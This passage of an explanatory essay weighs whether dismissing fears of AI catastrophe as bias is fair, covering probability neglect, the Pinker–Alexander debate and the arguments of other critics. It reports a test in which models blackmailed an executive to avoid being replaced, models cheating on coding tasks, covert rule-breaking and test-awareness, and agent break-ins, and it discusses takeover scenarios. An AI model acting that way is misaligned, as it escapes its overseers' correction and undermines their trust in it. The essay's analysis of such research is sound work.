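Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be why they hold their views. Koçak and colleagues also didn't judge which premises were correct. But most of the disagreements they found were about how AI works and what it will do, and evidence can help resolve both kinds. The 2022 tournament's next questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that human-level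 AI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

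## When does calling a fear a bias count against it?

Calling a fear a bias counts against it when the frightened person's judgment is the only evidence we have. It counts much less when that person has given reasons that others can check, because a reason is equally good or bad whoever gives it. In 2026 many critics of AI warnings argued that the warnings were mistaken and also explained why people believed them, usually by pointing to fear, science fiction or money.

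### Where a belief comes from

The *genetic fallacy* is rejecting a claim because of where the belief came from, rather than because of the reasons given for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but other chemists could check the structure against how benzene behaves in the laboratory, and it held up. Rejecting it after that because it came from a dream would have been an example of the fallacy.

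If Kekulé had offered nothing but his dream, the origin of his idea would have mattered a great deal. We often have to rely on people who can't give their reasons. A plumber may listen to an old pipe and say it is about to burst without being able to explain why, and the customer has to decide how much to trust the plumber.

Suppose 5% of old pipes are about to burst. A good plumber warns about 90% of those pipes and 10% of the others, so the warning has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of a burst from 5% to 32%. A nervous plumber warns about 95% of the pipes that are about to burst, but also about 60% of the others, so that warning has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 and raises the probability to 8%.

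Learning that the plumber is nervous therefore removes most of the warning's value as evidence. It doesn't push the probability below 5%, though, because his worry doesn't make the pipe any safer. If he points to a crack, the customer should still look at it.

A critic who shows that fear produced a warning about AI has given, at most, a reason to disregard the warning. The critic still needs separate evidence that the danger is small. In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong, without showing it, and then explaining how he became so silly.

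Most warnings about AI contain both reasons and hunches. Carlsmith published his reasons for each premise, so anyone can check them, but the 40% he gave to some premises was his own judgment. He also admitted that his overall estimate changed with his mood. A critic can fairly suspect that fear raised those figures. Hubinger's 10% is closer to a hunch, since he posted it without a calculation.

### Probability neglect

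The law professor Cass Sunstein gave one such bias its name. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when a risk arouses strong emotions, people tend to react to how bad the outcome is and ignore how unlikely it is. He cites experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, and public reactions to abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and anthrax.

The shock experiment was the work of Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich. They asked people what they would give to escape a brief electric shock that would hurt but do no harm. For one group the chance of the shock was 1%, and for a similar group it was 99%. Other people answered the same question about losing $20. Sunstein later gave the median answers in a column for Bloomberg Opinion:

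| What people would pay to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |

If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. People offered about $7, or 70 times that. They also overpaid to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, but by much less. They offered about $1, which is five times the average loss of 20 cents.

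Hsee and Rottenstreich set the probability themselves, so they could tell that people were neglecting it. Outside a laboratory, someone has to establish that a danger is unlikely before blaming people for ignoring the low probability. With anthrax in the mail, officials could at least compare the number of infections with the number of letters.

### The coronavirus column

In the same column, written in late February 2020, Sunstein applied the idea to the coronavirus. He wrote that nobody could yet specify the size of the threat, but that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". He thought most people in North America and Europe didn't need to worry much about catching the disease, even if they were traveling to countries with outbreaks, such as Italy. In his view, the disease was new and deadly enough to set off probability neglect. He recommended telling people how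 low their risk was compared with their risk of catching flu.

The evidence that week was mixed. China had locked down Wuhan in January and reported more than 24,000 cases by early February. On February 25 an official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told Americans to expect the virus to spread in their communities. But the United States had confirmed only a few dozen cases, and earlier outbreaks of new diseases, such as SARS, had died out after killing fewer than a thousand people.

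Professional forecasters were not alarmed either. Scott Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, April 2020) reports that on February 20 superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, but there were. The US stock market reached a record high on February 12, although it was falling fast by the time Sunstein's column came out. On March 11 the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic.

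Sunstein's low estimate was therefore ordinary, and he hedged it. He called the situation "very fluid", said he was describing the risk "as of now", and acknowledged that fear would grow unless the disease was soon under control. A defender could say that he was right about that week and unlucky in his timing.

That defense works for the risk of catching the virus on the day the column appeared, but not for people deciding whether to fly in April. Suppose one person in a million has a disease and the number of cases doubles every four days. After 40 days, about one person in a thousand has it. Someone who looks only at today's figure will think a sensible traveler is neglecting the probability, when the traveler is thinking about the probability at a later date.

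Sunstein's argument also had a flaw that was visible at the time. If no one could specify the size of the threat, he couldn't know that people's fear exceeded it. He also didn't report how likely the frightened people thought the threat was. A woman who postponed her vacation because she thought there was a 5% chance of a serious pandemic would not have been ignoring the probability, yet Sunstein expected people to cancel vacations, among other steps, without adequate reason.

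Alexander argues in his essay that predicting the pandemic in mid-February was really hard, and that the worse failure was in deciding what to do about a danger that might not arrive. If experts thought there was a 10% chance of a disaster, he argues, newspapers should have put the 10% in the headline. Many journalists instead treated the lack of proof as a reason not to worry.

Alexander's best example of good judgment is a February 6 article in which the journalist Kelsey Piper said that the virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but still might. She then wrote another urging readers to buy essential supplies. Her advice was right even though her forecast was too low, since spare food costs very little if the disease dies out. Alexander also praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people in February 2020 to prepare. She had given a similar warning about Ebola in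 2014, citing a prediction that there could be a million cases by the end of that year, but there were about 30,000.

Acting on small probabilities can also be expensive, as President Ford's swine flu program was. So the sensible response depends on the cost of the precaution as well as the probability and severity of the harm. A low estimate of the danger from Covid was defensible in February 2020, but that didn't mean worried people were irrational.

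The dispute over the column began almost at once. In late March the statistician Andrew Gelman complained, in *Stasi’s back in town*, that Sunstein had written a new column about why people keep believing falsehoods but hadn't mentioned his own. When a reader objected that Sunstein did correct mistakes, Gelman replied that correcting a mistake is different from admitting one. Sunstein had since written that it was all right to be scared of the virus, which corrected his advice, but he hadn't examined what was wrong with his earlier reasoning.

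If the facts were all that had changed, the reasoning could still be sound, and someone could use it again on the next new disease. The June 2020 journal article *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* argues that applying probability neglect to the pandemic wasn't justified, and suggests looking instead at the people who played the threat down. That seems right about the pandemic, but it doesn't refute the shock experiment, since people can neglect probabilities in a laboratory and still be right to fear a virus.

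### Pinker and Alexander

On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI, saying that Pinker had called worried people "paranoid and preposterous" long enough. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that debates reward clever put-downs and are decided by who is in the audience. He denied calling Alexander paranoid but stood by "preposterous" as a description of most AI doom scenarios. One was the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that is told to make paperclips and ends up using people's bodies as raw material.

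Alexander replied on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered at length on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Four days later, Robbins summarized the quarrel in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satirical scorecard written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Robbins points out that, despite the insults, both men think AI is dangerous and governments should regulate it.

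The table sorts their main arguments by subject. Some of the replies come from other people who have argued with Pinker over the years.

| Pinker's argument | Reply | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can't replace observation and experiment | AI models keep improving at many things at once, and nobody has shown that they must stop near human level | AI |
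| An intelligent tool has no reason to want to dominate anyone | A system can acquire goals its builders didn't intend, and power helps with most goals | AI |
| AI depends on chips and electricity that people provide | People will hand control over to it | AI and its users |
| Estimates of the odds of extinction are "moods with decimal points" | A rough calculation is still worth making | Worried people |
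| Worried people habitually build chains of dubious assumptions | The careful case for concern doesn't depend on a bias | Worried people and their arguments |

Alexander's deliberately simple answer to the argument about intelligence is that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, a later model will be more intelligent still, and at some point one will surpass people. He adds that mental abilities tend to be correlated, both in humans and across animal species. The same is true of AI models, since those best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

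This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to stay clumsy outside a few narrow tasks, but a weaker one to Pinker's point about experiments. A brilliant chemist still has to wait for a reaction to finish, and a superintelligence that wanted to design a virus or run its own factories would also have to run trials to find out what works. Its intelligence might reduce the number of trials it needed, but Alexander's examples don't show by how much. The need for trials is a reason to doubt that a catastrophe could happen very quickly, though it doesn't make one impossible.

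Alexander also lists Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two others, but GPT-4 could solve them. In 2023 he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Alexander points out that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

A record like that is a fair reason to trust Pinker's hunches about what AI won't be able to do less, but it doesn't weaken his point about experiments, because the strength of that point doesn't depend on who makes it.

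Readers in the online discussion *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quoted a line in which Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". The line is partly a claim about AI, but it also suggests that people are projecting human traits onto machines. One reader replied that Pinker had not understood the argument. Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't come with a craving for power, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't need one, since power helps with most goals. The important question is whether developers will build systems that pursue their goals persistently enough to resist being switched off, and the psychology of worried people doesn't help answer it.

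Pinker's point about chips and electricity is stronger against some forecasts than others. He opens his November essay with the ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped write, and the passage he quotes partly answers his objection. In that story, the AI covers the land with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone, so by then it no longer needs people. But it has to build the factories first, with human help or at least without human interference. The longer this takes, the more time people have to notice, and the less plausible extinction within a few years becomes.

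"Moods with decimal points" is a remark about the forecasters, but it is relevant because their estimates rest partly on judgment. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the probability of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, and it is fair to ask what shaped Alexander's judgment. Shermer (2026) also asks where such precise-sounding odds come from in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, an interview with Pinker. The same question applies to low estimates, including "preposterous", because leaving out the number doesn't give an estimate a better basis.

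Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker as saying that people who worry about AI share a "bad epistemic habit" of adding one dubious assumption after another, and that their discussions have lost touch with fields such as cognitive psychology and the history of technology. If he is right that the assumptions are dubious, that counts against the worry whether or not adding them is a habit. A reply to his earlier writing, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), says there is a careful case for AI safety that doesn't rely on cognitive biases, accepts that the risk is small, and concludes only that the problem deserves at least some resources.

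The angriest part of the exchange was about personal attacks. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or boosting other people who said, that AI worriers are scared because they are male and that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker said the accusation puzzled him and that he attacks ideas, not people. Whoever is right about what Pinker did, a person's sex and living arrangements don't affect whether their argument about how developers train AI systems is sound. Alexander's description of Pinker's writing on AI as "dishonorable" doesn't help his case either.

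### What the other critics said about AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, gave one of the better arguments of the autumn against extinction by 2030. He first defended Coxon against people spreading false stories about his career and politics. He then accepted that Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but saw less reason to think that those people understood how the world works outside their technical field.

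Marcus's main objection doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over, or will be soon, and he says they aren't yet superintelligent, though he presumes they eventually will be. Even if superintelligent machines were trying to take over and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how they would manage to kill every human being. He says he has never seen a convincing explanation from anyone who predicts this. He thinks the attempt in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is weak, and that people who fear extinction underestimate humanity and know very little about war.

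This fits RAND's findings on how hard it would be to kill everyone. It is a strong objection to fears of extinction within four years, but a weaker one to fears of extinction by 2060, because Marcus himself expects superintelligence to arrive at some point. It has little bearing on fears of a takeover that people survive.

Marcus also blames "Doomers" for making AI companies richer, saying that investors put in more money whenever someone says AI could kill us all. He may be right, and that would be a good reason to choose one's words carefully. But an accurate warning can still have bad effects, so the effect on investors has no bearing on whether AI could kill us all.

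The science writer Philip Ball was more interested in why people believe the warnings. In October he wrote that the real counterargument was about framing rather than numbers or probabilities, because the AI industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He may be right about the industry's influence. But someone deciding whether to expect a catastrophe in the next decade needs a probability, and can't get one from an account of who framed the debate.

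Ball's earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), is more useful on this. Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at his number. He also describes a CNN interview in which Coxon, asked how AI could cause extinction, pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face. Ball notes that this event was public, so no inside knowledge was involved. If anyone can examine an insider's evidence, the insider's job adds little to it.

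Ball also relays the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation of the break-in. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the Internet. According to Ball, the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. These claims are about AI, and they make the break-in weaker evidence that models are escaping human control. But they aren't very comforting, since future operators may not be paying attention either.

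The headline claim that working in the industry makes people less reliable is harder to support. Ball cites Hinton's views on AI consciousness, which Ball says cognitive scientists reject, and a prediction by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. These examples are reasons for caution about two people, but they don't show that insiders are less reliable than outsiders. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts underestimated AI's progress by less than the superforecasters did.

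Nathan Hamiel, who writes about the risks of new technology, offered the most psychological explanation. He said that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". He argued that people who watch films about murderous robots come to think such events are likely, and that those who spread the warnings hear mostly from each other and become more extreme to keep their audiences. He wasn't surprised by Hubinger's estimate, because Hubinger used to work at Yudkowsky's institute.

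Some of this is psychologically plausible. Picturing a Carter victory made students think it more likely, and a film helps people picture a robot uprising. But humans win in many of those films, so it isn't obvious whether they raise or lower the estimate. Hamiel gives no evidence that Hubinger's number came from films or from his old colleagues. People who work together may also share a belief because they have seen the same evidence.

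Hamiel's claims about AI deserve more attention because new evidence can support or refute each of them, whatever Coxon's state of mind. He says that Coxon's confidence depends on superintelligence, which doesn't exist, and on a rapid cycle of AI systems improving themselves, for which he saw no evidence. He also argues that people would notice a paperclip factory running out of control long before it killed everyone, and that people can easily manipulate AI systems, not just the other way around.

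### Following the money

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed motives people might have for exaggerating the danger of AI. Companies that train large models can use fear to get governments to burden their competitors. Entrepreneurs can impress investors by suggesting that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Others get attention, or sell services that help companies follow new rules. Ng had also seen people give mild warnings, receive praise and become more alarmist, then keep going because they wanted to stay consistent.

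Ng then qualified his argument, writing that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, that he usually sticks to the issues, and that arguments about substance matter most. He also disclosed an interest of his own, since he strongly supports open-source AI, which regulation might restrict.

Alexander argued in October 2026 that people with more to gain from the warnings aren't more alarmed, as they should be if commercial motives explained the warnings. Most of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation, and 72% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, didn't work in technology in 2013, when he was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Some people also gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign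 an agreement not to criticize the company.

This is good evidence against the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch. It doesn't rule out Ng's other explanation, because someone who gave warnings in 2013 and felt bound to stay consistent would still be giving them in 2026. A commercial motive could also affect how loudly a company repeats a sincere belief. Even so, Alexander worked out what else should be true if the warnings were a sales pitch and then checked, which critics who explain away beliefs seldom do with their own explanations.

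People can also profit from reassuring others about AI. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups promoted attacks on people who warned about AI, including claims that AI safety was a paid influence campaign. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. LeCun, who has "zero concerns" about extinction, runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. His financial stake is a reason not to accept his lack of concern on his word alone, but it doesn't refute his argument that AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

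People can believe reassuring things for reasons other than money. A researcher who has spent twenty years on AI would like that work to have been good for the world, so wishful thinking could lower their estimate of the risk, just as fear could raise it. The comfort of normality could lower it too, since most weeks resemble the one before. Alexander remembers people saying in early 2020 that there was no reason to panic because the United States had only ten COVID cases. He compares this to staying calm about an approaching asteroid because it is still several weeks away.

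Dismissing calm people as biased is no fairer than dismissing frightened ones. The superforecasters who gave 3% may have been too attached to normality, or they may have remembered that most outbreaks die out. We can't tell which from the number alone. If a critic can find a bias to explain any answer, finding one is almost no evidence that the answer is wrong.

### Which diagnoses were fair

The fair diagnoses of bias were about judgments that nobody else could check, and the people who made these diagnoses didn't use them in place of an argument about AI.

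| Diagnosis | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability neglect caused the fear of the coronavirus (Sunstein) | Misapplied | Nobody knew the probability, or what the frightened people thought it was |
| Extinction odds are "moods with decimal points" (Pinker) | Fair | The odds depend on personal judgment, though very low odds do too |
| Nobody knows where Hubinger's number came from (Ball) | Fair | He gave no calculation |
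| Working in AI makes people less reliable (Ball) | Unproven | A few bad predictions, with no comparison to outsiders |
| Films and closed circles produced the warnings (Hamiel) | Misapplied | No evidence about the people he named |
| Incentives and consistency encourage alarm (Ng) | Fair | He described a general pressure and declined to guess at individuals' motives |
| The warnings are a sales pitch (several critics) | Misapplied | People with nothing to sell are worried too |

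Better evidence could turn some of the weaker diagnoses into fair ones. Hamiel, for instance, could compare researchers who joined a safety group with similar researchers who applied but didn't get in. If both had given similar estimates of the risk beforehand and had seen the same evidence about AI since, but the members had become far more alarmed, he would have good reason to think that the safety group was influencing them. He would still need his arguments about self-improvement and paperclip factories to show that the members were wrong.

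## What does anxious elaboration look like in AI risk writing?

Anxious elaboration in writing about AI is easiest to spot when a claim gets stronger, or a list of dangers gets longer, without new evidence. Writers who fear AI do this in five common ways. Each closely resembles a sound argument, so a critic has to check the reasoning as well as the wording.

### "Could" turns into "will"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had a new strategy called "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the opening of the announcement, where Yudkowsky called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Many readers took the announcement seriously, although its date made it look like a joke.

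In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a writer known as Valentine (2025) lists things he hears in the community around LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated AI risk for years. He has belonged to that community since 2011, and one of the things he hears is that there is no point in saving for retirement. But a person who puts the risk of extinction at 10% will probably still need a pension. Valentine suspects, though he offers no data, that most people can't hold a figure like 10% in mind, and round it down to "It's not going to happen" or up to "It's guaranteed to happen". If he is right, even a careful warning can leave readers certain of disaster.

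The best-known example of "will" is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes their assurance that they "do not mean that as hyperbole" and describes them as believing that research will inevitably produce superintelligence. That description overstates their claim, because the title begins with "if" and they wrote the book to persuade people not to build it.

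Yudkowsky and Soares make a very strong claim when they call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). The second half doesn't follow from the first, because preferences we can't predict could still be aligned with ours.

The best defense is that almost any goal an AI could have might be fatal to us. Someone who dials a safe at random can't predict the number, but can be nearly sure that the safe will stay shut. The comparison holds only if developers are in effect choosing an AI's goals at random, and Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI start-up Mechanize, think they aren't. They argue that evolution could shape human brains only through genes, while training adjusts every part of a neural network directly. They expect an AI's values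 to follow its training fairly closely, just as people raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest usually come to condemn it too.

That is a good reason to doubt "vanishingly unlikely", but it doesn't show that developers will get the goals they want, since they have also trained models that cheat on coding tasks. Whether "will" is justified depends on how far training narrows the possible goals, and neither side has measured that for systems much more capable than today's.

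The severity of the outcome can also change during an argument. *Varieties of doom*, written from inside the debate, complains that people use "doom" for a range of outcomes, some milder than death, and respond to all of them with the fear of death. Evidence that people may lose influence to AI can then be mistaken for evidence that AI will kill them.

In his Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scott Alexander describes most people in AI safety, including himself, as uncertain and confused. He says MIRI told him it had "moral clarity" to offer instead.

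### "Can't rule it out" turns into "likely"

Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of catastrophe above 99%, compares controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues list his point about errors in self-modifying systems along with two other premises: mathematical checks on software never give complete certainty, and such a system could hide parts of its code elsewhere. He concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

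All of this could be true of a system that is very safe. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner's software will never fail, yet people sensibly board the plane. Like RAND's "could not rule out", the lack of a guarantee is consistent with a risk of 0.01% or 99%.

Yampolskiy's best defense is that small risks add up over time when there is no second chance. If an unrecoverable failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in a century is:

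1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

But this assumes that the annual risk never falls. If it started at 1% and halved every year as people learned to build safer systems, the total risk would never reach 2%. To get from "no guarantee" to "likely", Yampolskiy needs an estimate of the annual risk and a reason to expect it to persist.

### Every observation becomes confirmation

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares count whatever AI models do in favor of their theory. When a model is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its developers trained it to sound that way, so its friendliness is weak evidence of its motives. But they count bad behavior as support, citing a model that cheated on coding tasks, one that became absurdly flattering after an update, and one that called itself "MechaHitler".

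Under probability theory, a result and its opposite can't both raise the same estimate. If seeing bad behavior raises the estimate of a danger, seeing good behavior has to lower it. Yudkowsky explained this rule in a 2007 essay.

The two changes in probability don't have to be the same size, however. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's accountant is a thief. In any year, auditors find money missing 10% of the time if the accountant is a thief and 1% of the time if not. Missing money raises the probability of theft from 20% to 71%, while a clean audit lowers it only to 18.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares can likewise argue in their defense that bad behavior is strong evidence and good behavior is very weak evidence.

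Yudkowsky and Soares can't say that an AI's good behavior means nothing. Many clean audits are evidence that an accountant is honest, though they are weaker evidence if the accountant might be waiting for a chance to steal more, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI would do. But an AI that was waiting patiently wouldn't give itself away by cheating on coding tasks. They could answer that today's models aren't skilled enough to hide their motives. In that case, better behavior from more skilled models could mean either better motives or better hiding, so they should say beforehand what would count as evidence against their view.

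Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of friendly AI to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned. The comparison is a little unfair, because we know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison anyone, and we have no such experience with superintelligence. They also argue that the bad behaviors on the list look human rather than alien, since Hitler was a person. That counts against the word "alien", but it isn't very reassuring if a powerful AI might behave the same way.

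### The stakes replace the probability

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used an estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion, if humanity survives on Earth. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by just a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives:

10¹⁶ × 0.00000001 = 10⁸

A number that large can make the probability seem not to matter. In Bostrom's defense, he was calculating how much a reduction in risk is worth, not how likely extinction is, and insurers routinely multiply losses by probabilities. The mistake is to treat the size of the loss as a reason to expect it, or as a reason not to estimate how likely it is.

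Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes leads to a puzzle that Yudkowsky named *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands $100 and threatens to use magical powers to kill a trillion people if he doesn't get it. If his victim thinks there is a one-in-100-billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected number of deaths is 10, which seems worth $100 to prevent. If the victim lowers the chance to one in a quadrillion, the stranger can threaten a quintillion people, and the expected number rises to 1,000. He can always name a larger number, so anyone who simply multiplies will have to pay every stranger who tries this.

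Most people conclude that something has gone wrong, but philosophers disagree about what. Some would treat probabilities that are small enough as zero. Others think the larger the threat, the less likely it is that a stranger could carry it out.

The puzzle applies to someone who says that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would justify halting AI, but not to Hubinger's 10%, which is about the chance of rolling nine with two dice. A rule against acting on tiny probabilities wouldn't exclude a risk that large, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

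Critics can still argue that 10% is far too high, but they need evidence about AI, which the puzzle doesn't provide. They can also fairly object when someone defends 10% until challenged and then falls back on "even one in a trillion would be enough". A separate problem is that one donor or researcher may have only a tiny chance of preventing the catastrophe, even if the catastrophe itself is not unlikely. Voters face the same problem, which is a reason to consider what a whole group can achieve.

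### The search has no place to stop

Valentine remembers that in the 2010s, conversations at LessWrong community parties often drifted toward horrors such as infinite torture and Roko's basilisk. The basilisk, which first appeared in a 2010 post on the forum, is a hypothetical future AI that punishes anyone who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. To fear it, a person has to suppose that someone will build a superintelligence, that it will want to punish people for the past, and that it will be able to identify them, and each supposition makes room for another "what if?"

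Safety engineers do this kind of search for a living, and it can reveal real dangers. An engineer who had kept asking "what if?" at Browns Ferry might have noticed that one fire could reach all five cooling systems. But engineers also decide when to stop, for example when they have reduced the probability of each known fault below an agreed level. The worriers in the clinical studies tended to continue for as long as they felt bad, and feeling bad is a poor guide to whether serious dangers remain.

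In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine proposed that if the situation still felt much the same in January 2028, with doom still seeming imminent, the community should pause and ask whether distress was driving its warnings. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a stock if it falls to a set price.

One reader replied that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts expected the critical period around 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 wouldn't contradict them. Another pointed out that a delay is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, not about how dangerous it will be, and said that building one to find out how dangerous it is would be "like pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". That reader named some earlier signs that would be reassuring, such as better AI requiring even faster growth in computing power, or progress on new methods slowing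 down despite widespread use of AI coding tools.

A date alone is therefore a weak stopping rule, and adding a list of such signs would make it a good one. Valentine's condition was that things should feel "basically like" they did in mid-2025. That already seemed doubtful by November 2026, when an AI model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Fear in the body

In a 2022 LessWrong post, *Here's the Exit*, Valentine wrote more bluntly that he had come to believe bodily fear was driving much of the concern about AI. He recalled a time when even how an organization handled garbage at its workshops had seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. As he described it, people escape an inner pain by thinking hard about AI, and go back to those thoughts whenever the pain returns, much as an alcoholic goes back to drink. He advised them to notice what they felt in their bodies before trying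 to solve anything, because he thought people acting out of terror would make the danger worse.

Valentine said more than once that he wasn't denying the risk, and that the arguments for it might be perfectly correct. But he also proposed, as a test, that if your body is reacting as though to an emergency when your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, "then you are not perceiving reality accurately".

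One reader answered with a puzzle about a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a combination lock, and trying every combination would take about 28 hours. No particular minute is decisive, but the prisoner is right that the danger is real. Another reader replied that panic would only make the lock harder to open. Both points seem correct. Valentine's test can show that a person's reaction is unhelpful, but not that their belief is false.

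Some readers recognized themselves in the post. One said the advice would have helped them tremendously at an earlier time, though they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another said their inner experience was nothing like the one described ("Not even a little"), but they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Several would have welcomed the post if it had been about only some worried people. One complained that Valentine's diagnosis could be used to dismiss anything anyone cares about, including a baseball team.

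The last complaint identifies the post's main weakness. Valentine wrote that the need to have the question about real AI risk answered was "coming from the addiction to the game". If asking for an answer is a symptom, anyone who objects seems to confirm the diagnosis. Barnett and colleagues find the same error in Yudkowsky and Soares. In 2025 Valentine was more careful, accepting that his idea would be hard to disprove and that people confident in their view of AI could reasonably ignore it.

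To check it, one of his readers suggested a list of physical signs, such as a racing heart at the thought of AI, so that people could report which ones they had. Another proposed giving the same research problem to a frightened group and a calm group to see which made more progress. That experiment could show whether fear harms the work, which would be worth knowing whether the risk is large or small.

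### Has anyone tested the danger?

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, called the case for catastrophe unscientific in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He asked, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would recognize that danger was near. He said the usual answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!"

He is right that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity. But the conclusion that it would depends on premises about how AI models behave, and researchers have tested some of those premises.

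One premise is that a model may, without being told to, deceive people or break rules to reach a goal. In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a test in which models from several companies handled the email of a fictional business. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him. This result supports the premise. It also counts against Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, since a chess program isn't alive either but still selects moves that help it win.

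The same study also produced evidence against the worry, since the models didn't blackmail anyone in a version of the story where the replacement would share the model's goals and the company's plans no longer conflicted with them. The original scenario was also contrived, leaving a model few ways other than blackmail to achieve its goals.

Another premise is that developers can't remove this kind of behavior. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research reported that they had trained models to think through rules against covert action before acting. In one model, covert rule-breaking fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. This counts against the premise, but the trained models were also more likely to notice they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

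The break-ins of 2026 reached real companies' computers, which made the first premise more plausible, but they were weak evidence that people could not stop a more capable system.

Nobody has tested whether methods that work on today's models will keep working on AI more powerful than its overseers. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will have only one try, because an AI that can defeat humanity won't let anyone correct it. Barnett and colleagues reply that models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found problems and fixed them. They also doubt that AI will jump suddenly from harmless to unstoppable. They expect it to spend some time in between, like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world.

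Researchers can test part of this disagreement by checking whether a fix developed for one generation of models still works on the next. Barnett and colleagues should worry more if fixes kept failing as models became more capable, and Yudkowsky and Soares should worry less if they kept working.

### The same fear, written twice

Here are two invented passages about the same fear, that an AI agent will escape and people will lose control of it. The first is anxious elaboration.

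> (1) This summer an AI agent broke out of a test. (2) The next one could copy itself to computers all over the world. (3) By then it will be too late to switch it off, and it will take over the power grid and then the weapons. (4) The company says its new model behaves well, but a deceptive model would appear to behave well too. (5) Can anyone prove this won't happen? (6) With eight billion lives at stake, the odds hardly matter. (7) And what if terrorists get hold of it first?

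The second passage gives probabilities, alternatives and observations that would lower the estimate.

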